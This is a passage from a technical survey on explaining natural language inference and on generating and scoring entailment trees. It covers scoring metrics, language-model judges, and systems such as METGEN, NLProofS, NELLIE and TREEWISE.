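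Abzianidze estimates that LangPro could prove at least 20,000 of the million or more problems in existing human-labelled datasets. That would be about ten times the number of trees in EntailmentBank, but only around 2% of the problems. The collection would also be unrepresentative, because it would leave out anything LangPro can't prove. The framework doesn't yet handle counting or comparisons, and it isn't suited to inferences that are only likely, such as inferring "The man is outside" from "Man chopping wood with an axe".

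### Graphs for other kinds of sentence pair

Saha and colleagues released ExplaGraphs in 2021. Each example pairs a belief with an argument, and a system must decide whether the argument supports or counters the belief, then explain its answer with a graph. The nodes are short phrases, and the edges are everyday relations such as "causes", "is a" and "capable of". Suppose the belief is that cities should ban cars and the argument is that exhaust fumes make people ill. A graph could link cars to fumes, fumes to illness, and illness to something people don't want. This would explain why the argument is relevant, but it wouldn't show that a ban is justified, because other considerations might outweigh illness.

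Another approach compares the meanings of the two sentences as graphs. Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) turns a sentence into a graph of its concepts and the roles they play, such as who does something and to what. In AMR4NLI, a method from 2023, Opitz and colleagues measure how much of the hypothesis's graph is also in the premise's graph. The graph for "A man chops wood" would fit almost entirely inside the graph for "Man chopping wood with an axe", and the matching parts explain the high overlap. The graph for "The man is outside" would fit less well, because the premise doesn't mention being outside. Overlap can mislead when a small difference between the graphs is important, such as an added "not".

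The related task of interpretable sentence similarity is to explain how similar two sentences are. Annotators align short phrases from the two sentences, label each pair with a relation such as equivalent, opposite or more specific, and rate the pair's similarity from 0 to 5. The relations closely resemble those of natural logic, but the task has no rules for combining them into an inference, so two sentences can share nearly all their phrases and still contradict each other.

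### Why the neutral label resists proof

A pair is neutral if the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis. Showing this takes two possible situations that fit the premise, one where the hypothesis is true and one where it is false. In the tree-climbing example, the men could be brothers looking for a Frisbee or strangers rescuing a cat. A person can easily imagine both, but a program would also have to show that nothing in the premise or in the program's general knowledge rules either out.

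Many systems label a pair neutral when they can't establish entailment or contradiction. If LangPro lacked the fact that hovering is a kind of flying, one branch of the bird tableau would stay open and it would miss the contradiction. The result would be the same as for a truly neutral pair. QA-NatVer has no question for independence, so it assigns that relation when the answers for all the others are "no".

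Such proofs don't help readers much either. Krishna and colleagues asked people to predict ProoFVer's label from either its proof or the retrieved evidence. People were right 82% of the time with the proofs and 69% with the evidence. For "not enough information", the figures were nearly equal, at 67% and 65%. Readers often supplied the missing information from their own knowledge and chose one of the other labels.

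Labels for atoms show which part of the hypothesis lacks support, but they don't explain why that part is neutral. Another approach is to describe what further information would matter. Srikanth and Rudinger study updates, which are added sentences that make a neutral hypothesis more or less likely. In one example, the premise describes a person sweeping a pavement near a rubbish truck, and the hypothesis is that a garbage man is sweeping up where a can spilled. Learning that the person wears a city uniform makes it much more likely that this is a garbage man sweeping up a spill, but doesn't change how likely it is that there is a can.

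An update identifies something the premise leaves open, but doesn't prove that the pair is neutral. GPT-4o correctly predicted an update's effect on the whole hypothesis 93% of the time, but its effect on individual atoms only 77% of the time. Even when it was wrong about the atoms that mattered most, it was right about the whole hypothesis 76% of the time.

### Comparing the forms

Abzianidze rates free-text explanations as comprehensive but hard to score automatically, and word highlights and relations between spans as less comprehensive but easier to score. The table extends this comparison to the other forms of explanation.

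| Form | Labels covered | Completeness | Ease of scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words | All three | Low: shows which words matter but not how they relate | Easy |
| Free text | All three | Varies: often leaves steps to the reader | Hard |
| Entailment tree | Entailment | High: states every conclusion, but not the rule behind it | Moderate: the wording of conclusions varies |
| Natural logic proof | All three, with neutral often the default | Moderate: gives a relation for each phrase, but not the reason for it | Easy if the phrases are aligned in the same way |
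| Span labels | All three | Low: show where the label comes from but not why | Easy |
| Atom labels | All three | Low: same as for spans, but in full statements | Moderate: the atoms themselves can differ |
| Tableau proof | Entailment and contradiction | High: can include every rule and word relation | Easy |
| Belief and argument graph | Support and counter | Moderate: shows relevance, not proof | Hard: many different graphs can be correct |
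| Overlap of meaning graphs | Mainly entailment | Low: shows which parts match | Easy for the label, harder for the explanation |
| Aligned phrases for similarity | None | Moderate: relates the phrases but draws no inference | Easy |

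## Scoring a predicted structure against a reference

A program can compare three parts of an entailment tree with a reference: the facts chosen as leaves, the links between statements, and the intermediate conclusions. The leaves come from a numbered list, so it is clear whether two trees use the same fact. The conclusions are newly written sentences, which are hard to compare for the same reason that free-text rationales are hard to score with BLEU. Dalvi and colleagues therefore match predicted conclusions to reference conclusions first, then score each of the three parts separately.

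### Matching the conclusions of two trees

The matching ignores wording and looks only at the facts beneath each conclusion. For every intermediate conclusion, the program collects all the leaves that lead to it, directly or through other conclusions. It then compares each predicted set of leaves, *A*, with each reference set, *B*, using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of leaves in both sets divided by the number in either:

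*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The program pairs each predicted conclusion with the most similar reference conclusion, taking the first if there is a tie. If a predicted conclusion shares no leaves with any reference conclusion, the program pairs it with a blank sentence and counts it as wrong.

The tree about melting chocolate has six facts:

1. Matter in the solid phase has a definite shape.
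2. Chocolate is usually a solid.
3. Chocolate is a kind of substance.
4. Matter in the liquid phase has a variable shape.
5. Melting means changing from a solid to a liquid by increasing heat energy.
6. Chocolate melts in sunlight.

Suppose a system builds the same tree but omits fact 2, which the reasoning doesn't need. It combines facts 1 and 3 directly to conclude "Chocolate in the solid state has a definite shape." The scoring program compares the set {1, 3} with the leaves under each conclusion in the reference tree.

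| Reference conclusion | Its leaves | In both sets | In either set | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate is a kind of solid substance. | 2, 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Chocolate in the solid state has a definite shape. | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Chocolate changes from a solid to a liquid when it melts. | 5, 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Melted chocolate will have a variable shape. | 4, 5, 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

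The second row has the highest similarity, so the program makes the right match despite the missing fact.

### The four scores

Dalvi and colleagues then calculate a score for each part of the tree and one for the whole:

- **Leaves:** a leaf is correct if the reference tree also uses it.
- **Steps:** a step is correct if its premises are exactly those of the matching reference step.
- **Intermediate conclusions:** a conclusion is correct if its wording is close enough to that of its match.
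- **Whole tree:** the tree scores 1 if all three parts are perfect, and 0 otherwise.

The first three use F1, which penalises both missing and superfluous items. It equals twice the number of correct items divided by the total number of items in the two trees. The chocolate prediction would receive these scores:

| Part | In the prediction | In the reference | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
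| Leaves | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0.91 |
| Steps | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Intermediate conclusions | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.86 |
| Whole tree | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The predicted tree is arguably better than the reference because it reaches the same hypothesis without an unnecessary fact. A system that copied that fact would score 1 on every metric.

Dalvi and colleagues compare the wording of conclusions using BLEURT, a language model trained to predict how people would rate the similarity of two sentences. A conclusion counts as correct if its BLEURT score is above 0.28, a threshold they chose using some of 300 pairs they had labelled by hand. The results matched human judgments on 88% of the pairs that people considered correct and 80% of those they considered incorrect, so the test would accept about one wrong conclusion in five. If its errors were independent, a tree with three good intermediate conclusions would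 have only a 68% chance of having all three accepted.

### Valid trees that score zero

The step score has a more serious problem, because it treats one way of grouping the facts as the only correct one. Suppose the reference combines three facts in a single step:

```
Genetic information goes from DNA to RNA to proteins.
├── Translation follows transcription.
├── Transcription takes genetic information from DNA to RNA.
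└── Translation takes it from RNA to proteins.
```

A system might use two steps:

```
Genetic information goes from DNA to RNA to proteins.
├── Translation happens after genetic information
│   has gone from DNA to RNA.
│   ├── Translation follows transcription.
│   └── Transcription takes genetic information from DNA to RNA.
└── Translation takes it from RNA to proteins.
```

The leaves score 100% because both trees use the same three facts. The steps score 0% because neither predicted step has the same three premises as the reference step. The whole tree also scores 0, even though both trees are valid and the predicted tree follows the annotation rule about small inferences more closely. The second valid tree that Dalvi and colleagues show for the chocolate question gets the same scores, with all six leaves correct but no correct steps.

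To see how often this matters, human judges checked 50 predicted trees from the task that supplies only the reference leaves. They found 58% entirely correct, while the automatic score for the task was about 35%. With so few trees, the true figure could be anywhere from about 44% to 72%, but even 44% is well above the automatic score. In a separate sample of 50 trees that the automatic scorer had marked as imperfect, about a quarter were valid.

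Scoring errors probably affect larger trees more. When the input included distractors, the first model reproduced 79% of the one-step reference trees, 18% of the two-step trees and none of those with five or more steps. Larger trees are harder to build, but they also allow more valid arrangements and contain more conclusions for BLEURT to misjudge, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the drop comes from worse reasoning.

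### Teachers' ratings of WorldTree explanations

WorldTree explanations have no steps or new conclusions, so scoring them only requires comparing sets of facts. But as the TextGraphs organisers found, a single reference misses good alternatives. *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* gives the example of a question about what is likely to happen when trees are cleared from land, where the answer is soil erosion. The reference explanation contains the facts that trees are plants, that plants have roots, that roots inhibit erosion, and that removing an inhibitor lets a process happen. One system's explanation included the facts that tree roots decrease soil erosion and that erosion increases with deforestation. This explanation was good, but it scored zero because it shared no facts with the reference.

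The researchers asked three experienced science teachers to rate other facts that might belong in an explanation. Two ranking models each proposed 20 facts per question, and the researchers added any reference facts that both had missed. Two teachers rated each of the resulting 126,000 facts from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (central to the question). The 2021 competition used these ratings.

The teachers gave the same rating 61% of the time (a kappa of 0.46), and most disagreements were by a single point. Some teachers preferred fuller explanations than others did. They considered 98.5% of the reference facts relevant, but they also found about 18 relevant facts per question that were missing from the reference, which contained six on average.

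Collecting more references wouldn't easily solve this. R4C has three references per question and scores a system against the closest, but its explanations mostly combine two or three facts. There are 134,596 ways to choose six facts from 24 relevant ones. Most of these sets wouldn't make a complete explanation, but there are too many to check them all.

The researchers therefore judged whole explanations by hand for 50 questions. They compared three systems whose explanations had about eight facts each: one that generated facts as text, one that took the top of a ranked list, and one that filled in templates. They measured two properties:

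- **Relevance** is the share of facts that bear on the question. The automatic version counts any fact the teachers hadn't rated as irrelevant.
- **Completeness** means that the facts lead from the question to the answer without a significant gap. The automatic version requires every reference fact that the teachers had rated as important.

The figures below are percentages.

| System | Relevant facts, automatic | Relevant facts, by hand | Complete explanations, automatic | Complete explanations, by hand |
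|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 53 | 82 | 10 | 44 |
| Ranker | 72 | 93 | 36 | 72 |
| Templates | 74 | 79 | 21 | 44 |

The automatic score missed at least half of the complete explanations. It also rated the templates twice as high as the generator, although people found no difference between them. One author made the initial judgments of completeness, which could have introduced bias, but a teacher agreed with 89% of them.

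A change of reference can also reverse a ranking. The ranker had a mean average precision of 0.49 against the original explanations, the lowest of three ranking models. The other two scored 0.54 and 0.57. When every fact the teachers considered important counted as correct, the ranker came first with 0.63, compared with 0.58 and 0.61. This comparison favours the ranker, because it was the only one trained on the teachers' ratings. Even so, its 14-point gain is far larger than many of the differences researchers have used to choose between methods.

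Old leaderboards are therefore weak evidence about which kind of system explains best. Large differences may well be real, since the ranker's explanations were the most complete by either measure in the 50-question study. Comparing two versions of one system is probably more reliable than comparing different kinds of system, because scoring against a reference is likely to underrate both versions by similar amounts.

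### Scores that need no reference

Another approach is to examine the explanation itself. Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *ReCEval*, score a chain of reasoning for correctness and informativeness. For correctness, they use a natural language inference model to estimate whether each conclusion follows from the premises in its step, and whether it contradicts anything earlier. For informativeness, they measure how much a step helps a language model predict the answer:

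gain of step *i* = log *P*(answer | steps 1 to *i*) − log *P*(answer | steps 1 to *i* − 1)

A step has a positive gain if it makes the answer more probable. A step that only repeats an earlier one should have a gain close to zero. The chain gets the score of its worst step, since one bad inference can undermine everything after it.

The correctness score developed by Prasad and colleagues detects artificial errors well. When they inserted invented conclusions into EntailmentBank explanations, the score had a correlation of 0.89 with the presence of an error. On solutions that language models wrote, the correlation with people's ratings of overall quality was only 0.36 for maths problems and 0.22 for questions about a passage. An earlier set of measures, ROSCOE, reached 0.28 and 0.20. Artificial errors are easier to find partly because each altered chain contains only one, surrounded by text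 that people wrote carefully.

By the informativeness score, 27% of the unaltered, human-written EntailmentBank chains also had at least one step that did not make the answer easier to predict. Some of these steps may be unnecessary, but others may be useful to a child and redundant for a language model that already encodes the fact.

A good score for one property doesn't guarantee another. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, distinguish four:

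- **Groundedness:** the step agrees with the information supplied.
- **Validity:** the step contains no error of inference.
- **Coherence:** earlier steps supply what the step needs.
- **Utility:** the step helps to reach the correct answer.

In one benchmark that Lee and Hockenmaier review, a classifier trained on natural language inference judged groundedness well, but its accuracy in judging validity was more than 10 points below that of language models. Coherence is the hardest criterion to define, because people disagree about which steps a writer can leave out. EntailmentBank's annotators treated "A part of something is present in that something" as necessary, while the annotators of a later dataset did not. Lee and Hockenmaier found no objective measure of such gaps.

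### Language models as judges

Language models can judge all of these properties from written instructions. *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* (2024) has GPT-4 score every step of a tree, then reports a "tree integrity" score alongside answer accuracy. This gives credit to valid trees that differ from the reference, but the result depends on the judge.

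A known weakness of model judges is a preference for longer explanations. In *Reasoning Consensus*, Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026) combined the reasoning of several models into graphs and had Claude Opus 5.5 compare two explanations of the same answer for grounding, soundness and gaps. Although they told it to ignore length, each doubling of one explanation's length relative to the other multiplied the odds of choosing it by about 3.3. Reversing the order of the explanations also changed the judge's choice in 15% of pairs. They corrected for length statistically but didn't test whether people would prefer the same explanations.

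Studies that compare judges with people report very different levels of agreement. The highest figures come from yes-or-no questions with clear criteria. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) tested a judge on 2,598 responses to questions that require several facts, and reports that the judge agreed with human decisions between 97.3% and 99.7% of the time, depending on the criterion. Agreement was lowest on whether every step was justified. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a smaller model and two of the authors agreed on 89.3% of 664 yes-or-no items about models' reasoning, and agreed 80.7% of the time about which step an item referred to.

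The judge agrees less with people when it has to give a grade, but people also agree less with each other. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), two people with expertise in chemistry graded 60 pieces of reasoning about experiments. On how well the reasoning predicted results, the judge's grades correlated with theirs at 0.59 and 0.72, and the two people's grades correlated with each other at 0.65. When the grades were averaged for each model, all three correlations were above 0.85. A judge can therefore be reliable enough to compare models but unreliable on a single explanation.

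Results were much weaker for legal reasoning. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7's grades correlated with human grades at 0.16 for comprehensiveness and 0.24 for conciseness. The three human annotators usually gave grades within a point of each other, but because most grades were so similar, their agreement was barely better than chance. A low correlation doesn't show much about the judge when nearly every answer gets a similar grade.

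The choice of human raters matters too. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) found that one model's ratings of 1,600 news summaries had an average correlation of 0.55 with experts' ratings and 0.04 with crowd workers' ratings. The crowd workers agreed with one another, so their ratings weren't random, but they were responding to something different from the experts. The same could easily happen with explanations, since teachers and students may want different amounts of detail.

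*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends explicit checks, such as recalculating the arithmetic or running a proof checker, over judgments of plausibility wherever possible. Few EntailmentBank steps allow either check in their current form.

### What structure makes easier to score

Marking the parts of an explanation helps a program assess it. Prasad and colleagues normally have to guess which words in a step are premises and which are the conclusion. When they took this information from the EntailmentBank trees instead, and changed nothing else about the measure, the correlation for one of their correctness measures rose from 0.71 to 0.89 on invented conclusions.

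Combining judgments in a graph can also compensate for a weak model. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) uses a small natural language inference model to look for errors in answers based on supplied documents. The model found 64% of the errors when it compared statements in pairs, and 93% when a program combined its judgments in a graph. A language model found 92%. But the graph method failed when answers paraphrased their sources, because the small model treated paraphrases as unsupported.

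Exact comparison can only partly score an entailment tree. The leaves have fixed identities and the links are explicit, so a program can compare both without error. But scoring also requires judging whether a new sentence means the same as the reference, and an exact comparison of links is misleading when the facts can be combined in several valid ways.

Calling a graph "valid" may mean only that it has the correct form. Parulekar and colleagues report that 95.3% of the graphs they extracted from models' reasoning were valid, but their appendix shows that this figure comes from format checks, such as whether a graph has exactly one conclusion and no loops. They also asked people whether the original reasoning supported the extracted steps. In 90 judgments of 30 steps, the answer was "yes" 64% of the time and "partly" 32%.

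## Generating an entailment tree

The first model trained on EntailmentBank was EntailmentWriter, which Dalvi and colleagues built from T5, a language model that turns one text into another. EntailmentWriter generates the whole tree in a single pass. Later systems build the tree one step at a time, working forwards from the facts, backwards from the hypothesis, or both.

### Writing the whole tree at once

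T5 can only output text, so Dalvi and colleagues had to turn each tree into a line of text. They numbered the input sentences *sent1*, *sent2* and so on, and called the hypothesis *hypot*. The steps run from the leaves to the root, with "&" for "and" and "->" for "entails". Each new conclusion gets a label, such as *int1*, followed by its wording. With its six facts numbered as before, the tree about melting chocolate would look like this (the line breaks are only for readability):

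```
sent2 & sent3 -> int1: Chocolate is a kind of solid substance;
sent1 & int1 -> int2: Chocolate in the solid state has a definite shape;
sent5 & sent6 -> int3: Chocolate changes from a solid to a liquid when it melts;
sent4 & int3 -> int4: Melted chocolate will have a variable shape;
int2 & int4 -> hypot
```

The largest version of the model has 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It produced a perfect tree about a third of the time when given only the right leaves, but just 3% of the time with the full corpus.

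The full corpus doesn't fit into T5's input, so a separate program first retrieves 25 sentences for each question. Dalvi and colleagues report that these included 66.1% of the needed facts on average. *Entailment Tree Explanations via Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner* reports 59.8% for the same program. It also reports that the program found every needed fact for only 34.7% of the trees, so even a perfect tree builder would have failed on about two thirds of the questions.

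Many errors did not come from retrieval. Dalvi and colleagues checked 100 steps from imperfect trees and judged 30 correct and another 13 nearly correct. In 41% of the faulty steps, the conclusion just repeated a premise. The training trees may have encouraged this, since their conclusions often share most of their words with the premises. In another 47%, the conclusion didn't follow from the premises, because the model had used a fact from its input that wasn't in the step.

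Of 50 imperfect trees examined, about half had a missing or incorrect leaf. One tree meant to explain why mosquitoes move towards carbon dioxide left out the fact that mosquitoes eat animal blood, so nothing connected the gas to food. About a fifth had the right leaves but combined them badly. For a question about whether a person can see someone in a dark room, the model concluded that a person outside can see the person inside, which contradicts the answer it was meant to explain. A few trees contained conclusions that no later step used, or stated the hypothesis too early and then derived it again.

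A model that writes the tree in one pass can't correct such errors, so a bad conclusion affects every later step that uses it.

### Building forwards from the facts

A forward system starts with the facts and adds one conclusion at a time:

```
known = the supplied facts
repeat:
    choose two or more statements from known
    write a conclusion that follows from them
    score the partial tree and decide whether to continue with it
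    add the conclusion to known
until the conclusion is the hypothesis
```

Dividing the work into steps makes little difference by itself. In *METGEN*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a smaller EntailmentWriter to write one step at a time. Its rate of perfect trees rose from 23.2% to 25.0% with distractors and from 34.4% to 35.0% with only the right leaves. Larger gains came from better ways of choosing and checking the steps.

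METGEN has separate modules for three kinds of inference: substitution, conjunction and applying a rule. Each has a deductive version, which writes a conclusion from two premises, and an abductive version, which writes a missing premise. The deductive substitution module would combine "Light that hits a reflective object is reflected" and "A mirror is a reflective object" into "Light that hits a mirror is reflected". The abductive one would start from that conclusion and the fact about mirrors, and write the general statement about reflective objects. METGEN then searches for a proof of the new statement from the remaining facts, so it can work from both ends of the tree.

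A second model, the controller, selects which steps to try. With 25 facts there are 300 possible pairs, plus 25 ways to combine the hypothesis with a single fact. The controller scores all of these and passes the best 10% to the modules. It then scores the resulting partial trees and keeps the ten best for the next round. This method, called beam search, lets METGEN recover when the partial tree that first looked best turns out to be a mistake.

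The controller matters more than any other part. When Hong and colleagues replaced it with a simple measure of sentence similarity, the rate of perfect trees on inputs with distractors fell from 28.0% to 3.2%. Removing the abductive modules lowered the rate by only one percentage point.

The automatic scores understate METGEN's improvement. METGEN always combines two premises at a time, so it can't match a reference tree that combines three or more in one step, as 26% of the test trees do. Three students therefore checked 100 steps from each system by hand. They judged 70% of METGEN's steps valid, compared with 38% for an EntailmentWriter of similar size. Only 2% of METGEN's steps relied on an unstated premise, down from 17% for EntailmentWriter, probably because each METGEN module receives only the two statements it combines and can't use a fact from elsewhere.

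IRGR addresses the retrieval problem by searching the corpus before each step. The first search uses only the hypothesis. Each later search also uses the step IRGR has just written, so it can find facts that have little in common with the hypothesis. For example, explaining why an astronaut needs oxygen in a spacesuit requires the fact that a human is a kind of animal, which a search for astronauts and oxygen could easily miss.

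Using the full corpus, IRGR reproduced 11.5% of the reference trees, or about 39 of 340, while EntailmentWriter reproduced about 10 trees. Without the repeated searches, IRGR reproduced 8.2%. Most of the remaining gain came from improving the first search, which uses the first 15 facts it finds to look for others. Without that improvement either, the rate was 3.2%.

A third system, NLProofS, concentrates on checking each step. In *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search*, Yang, Deng and Chen (2022) argue that any forward system given the hypothesis tends to write conclusions that lead towards it, whether or not they follow from the premises. Without the hypothesis, its conclusions are more often valid, but many are irrelevant. NLProofS therefore gives the hypothesis to the model that writes the steps and uses a separate model, the verifier, to score them. The verifier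 isn't given the hypothesis unless the hypothesis is the conclusion of the step being scored.

The score of a conclusion *u* that follows from *v*₁ to *v*ₙ is

score(*u*) = min(score of the step, score(*v*₁), …, score(*v*ₙ))

Every leaf scores 1, so the tree's score is that of its weakest step. If four steps in the chocolate tree scored 0.9 and the last scored 0.6, the tree would score 0.6. This rule doesn't penalise length. Five steps that each score 0.9 give a tree score of 0.9, whereas multiplying the scores would give 0.59.

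NLProofS quickly writes one complete tree, then looks for improvements. It picks part of a tree, writes several possible next steps, and scores each one by averaging the verifier's score and the writing model's confidence. It stores the steps in a graph so it can return to an earlier point and try a different route. The search ends when a round changes nothing, and NLProofS outputs the best tree in the graph. With distractors, it reproduced 33.3% of the reference trees. It chose exactly the right leaves for 58.8%, compared with 46.1% for the best earlier system.

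The table gives the percentage of perfect trees.

| Sentences supplied | EntailmentWriter | Later systems |
|---|---|---|
| Right leaves only | 35.3 | METGEN 37.0 |
| Right leaves and distractors | 25.6 | METGEN 28.0, NLProofS 33.3 |
| Full corpus | 2.9 | METGEN 8.6, IRGR 11.5 |

These scores date from 2021 and 2022, and all the systems used models that are tiny by current standards, but the differences between the scores still show which parts of the task were difficult. Given the right leaves, METGEN improved on EntailmentWriter by less than two points, while better search roughly quadrupled the rate for the full corpus.

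### Searching backwards from the hypothesis

A backward system starts with the hypothesis and looks for simpler statements that would be enough to prove it. Expert systems, which apply hand-written rules to a store of facts, have long worked this way. Weir, Clark and Van Durme (2022), in *NELLIE*, replaced the hand-written rules with a language model that proposes decompositions of any statement. In simplified form, the search works like this:

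```
prove(h, depth):
    for each of 15 facts retrieved for h:
        if the fact entails h, return the fact
    if depth has reached the limit, fail

    pairs = decompositions of h proposed by the language model
    remove the pairs that fail the filters

    for each pair (p, q):
        if the corpus entails both p and q, return the pair
    for each pair (p, q):
        if prove(p, depth + 1) and prove(q, depth + 1) both succeed,
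            return the pair with its proofs
    fail
```

The search checks every pair against the corpus before decomposing any further, since a short proof may already be available. The full version can return several proofs and, like NLProofS, scores each by its weakest part. It skips any branch that can't score higher than the best proof so far.

A hypothesis usually has many reasonable decompositions, but the corpus supports few of them. NELLIE therefore proposes 120 pairs of premises for each statement. The model generates 40 freely and another 40 from templates based on WorldTree's tables, such as "… is a kind of …", to make a match in the corpus more likely. For the last 40, it starts with a retrieved fact and generates only the other premise.

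The example below is a simplified version of one of NELLIE's published proofs.

```
The particles in a block of iron move faster as it melts.      [hypothesis]
├── A block of iron is a kind of object.                       [fact]
└── The particles in an object move faster when it melts.      [proposed]
    ├── Melting means changing from a solid into a liquid
    │   by adding heat energy.                                 [fact]
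    └── The particles in an object move faster when
        it gains heat energy.                                  [fact]
```

NELLIE first looks up the hypothesis and finds no fact that entails it. It then proposes 120 pairs of premises, of which about 100 remain after removing duplicates. Suppose ten pass the filters. NELLIE looks up both premises of each pair, which takes 20 lookups. In the pair shown, it finds the first premise but not the second, so it decomposes the second in the same way. This time, one of the ten surviving pairs has both premises in the corpus, which completes the proof.

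The amount of computation depends heavily on which pair NELLIE tries first. Under the table's assumptions, the search goes at most two levels deep, ten pairs survive for each statement, and each of the first ten pairs has one unproved premise.

| | Right pair tried first | Right pair tried last |
|---|---|---|
| Statements decomposed | 2 | 11 |
| Pairs proposed | 240 | 1,320 |
| Calls to the language model for proposals | 6 | 33 |
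| Pairs checked by the filters | about 200 | about 1,100 |
| Lookups in the corpus | 41 | 221 |

NELLIE makes few calls because it requests 40 pairs at a time. But under the same assumptions, a full five-level search would decompose 11,111 statements and propose more than 1.3 million pairs. NELLIE allows up to five levels, so Weir and colleagues stop each search after 180 seconds.

To answer a multiple-choice question, NELLIE turns each option into a hypothesis and picks the one with the best-scoring proof. It answered 71.4% of the EntailmentBank questions correctly. Entailer, an earlier backward system with almost four times as many parameters, answered 73.2%, and a version of Entailer the same size as NELLIE answered at most 64.9%. Weir and colleagues read 50 of the trees NELLIE built for correct answers and found 39 fully acceptable. Most of the others had a gap in one step.

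TREEWISE, from *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, extends this search to longer texts such as Wikipedia passages. It also works through the tree level by level:

```
queue = [the hypothesis]
while the queue has statements and the budget of 80 lasts:
    take the next statement h from the queue
    retrieve up to 30 passages that may be relevant to h
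    if a passage entails h:
        mark h as proved
    else if h paraphrases an earlier statement:
        reuse the branches of that statement
    else:
        write 30 inferences from the passages
        write 40 decompositions of h (80 for the original hypothesis)
        merge duplicates and remove those that fail the filters
        add the remaining premises to the queue
    stop if there is a proof that no open branch could beat
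```

The check for paraphrases saves time because NELLIE often tried to prove the same statement in slightly different words, and if the corpus didn't support one version, it probably didn't support the others. The inferences from the passages add a forward step to the backward search by turning long passages into single statements that a decomposition can use. TREEWISE can also split a statement into three premises, while NELLIE always uses two.

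TREEWISE prompts ChatGPT, a language model, to propose decompositions, so it needs no training examples for that part. Its creators compared it with two simpler ways of prompting the same model, which write the tree either all at once or one step at a time. Each simpler method had five attempts per answer, and all three systems used the same trained scorer. The figures are percentages of correct answers to the EntailmentBank questions.

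| Method | Facts from WorldTree | Passages from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| TREEWISE | 79.2 | 73.2 |
| Whole tree at once | 68.7 | 57.6 |
| One step at a time | 66.4 | 56.8 |

TREEWISE's advantage grew from about 11 points to 16 when the source was harder to use. Its trees also scored higher when GPT-4 rated their weakest steps. But TREEWISE can propose more than 3,200 decompositions for one hypothesis, so some of the advantage may come from making far more attempts rather than from searching backwards.

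### Comparing the two directions

The amount of computation a forward search needs depends mainly on the number of facts. With 25 facts there are 300 pairs to consider, and with WorldTree's 9,000 there are about 40 million. A forward system must therefore narrow the corpus down first, which may discard a necessary fact. A backward search can handle a large corpus because it uses each new statement as a search query. The computation it needs depends on how many decompositions pass the filters and how deep the search goes.

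Forward systems are better grounded because every leaf comes from the supplied text. A backward system generates its premises and then has to find support for them. Skipping that search takes much less computation. Entailer stops when its own language model rates a statement as true, so it tries a few dozen decompositions at most, while NELLIE may need hundreds or thousands. Dalvi and colleagues trained a version of EntailmentWriter that receives no facts and writes the leaves itself. Asked what to do about an injured ankle, it wrote that icing an injured body part can reduce pain and that an ankle is a body part. About 35% of its trees were valid and informative, but readers had no source to check the leaves against.

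An entailment tree can be wrong even if all its leaves are true. In one of NELLIE's errors, the hypothesis was that planting a tree harms an ecosystem. The corpus supported both premises, that planting trees is a human activity and that human activity can harm an ecosystem. But the hypothesis doesn't follow, because planting trees may not be one of the human activities that do harm.

A forward search can also draw valid conclusions that never lead to the hypothesis, while a backward search stays on topic but can produce a good decomposition with a premise that isn't in the corpus. When Weir and colleagues examined 136 of NELLIE's wrong answers, the most common problem was that it had found no proof of the correct option. Adding everyday facts to the corpus, such as that a suit of armour is made of metal, raised NELLIE's accuracy by 11 to 12 points on another set of science questions.

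A failure to find a proof is as hard to interpret as a neutral label, because the hypothesis may be false, the corpus may lack a necessary fact, or the search may have run out of time.

### Recovering trees from scientific papers

Much more capable models can now produce a tree from a prompt, without special training. In *ARCHE*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested ten language models on a harder version of the task. Each model received the introduction to a scientific paper, along with short claims taken from it and from the abstracts of the papers it cites. The model had to reconstruct the argument for the paper's main idea as a tree, adding any unstated premises. The 70 papers came from *Nature Communications*, half in biology and half in the physical sciences. Their introductions averaged 31 sentences and 27 citations.

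In ARCHE, the model must label each step as deduction, induction or abduction, whereas EntailmentBank's steps all have the same label. Deduction applies a general rule to a case, induction generalises from cases, and abduction infers an explanation for an observation. The model also labels the role of each premise, such as "rule" or "case". A program checks the form of the tree and, if it finds a fault such as a loop or a disconnected statement, prompts the model to repair it.

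Because there is no reference tree, three language models vote on whether each step is valid. Their verdicts matched human judgments more than 88% of the time. A second score, coverage, is the share of the paper's key scientific terms that appear in valid steps. The table shows five of the ten models, with both scores as percentages.

| Model | Valid steps | Coverage | Steps per tree |
|---|---|---|---|
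| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 41.4 | 54.1 | 13.2 |
| o3 | 35.6 | 60.5 | 11.7 |
| Grok 3 | 33.1 | 53.8 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 24.2 | 69.7 | 11.0 |
| GPT-4o | 15.8 | 24.3 | 9.2 |

No model did best on both scores. Longer trees didn't help much. Grok 4 wrote the most steps per tree, 20.1, but only 4.9 of them were valid, about as many as in o3's trees.

These figures are a weaker measure of reasoning than they seem. A step with the wrong combination of labels counted as invalid even if its conclusion followed. Between 74 and 87% of Grok 3's correctly labelled steps were valid, depending on the kind of inference. Since only 33.1% of all its steps counted as valid, more than half probably failed because of their labels. Li and colleagues interpret the labelling errors as a failure to understand the structure of the inferences, but a model could also make a sound inference and mislabel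 it. Some of the models under test were also among the voters, and may have favoured their own steps.

All ten models date from 2024 or 2025, and several generations of stronger models have followed. The results reflect a period when models could write fluently about a paper but often failed to set out its argument in a prescribed form.

### Merging several lines of reasoning

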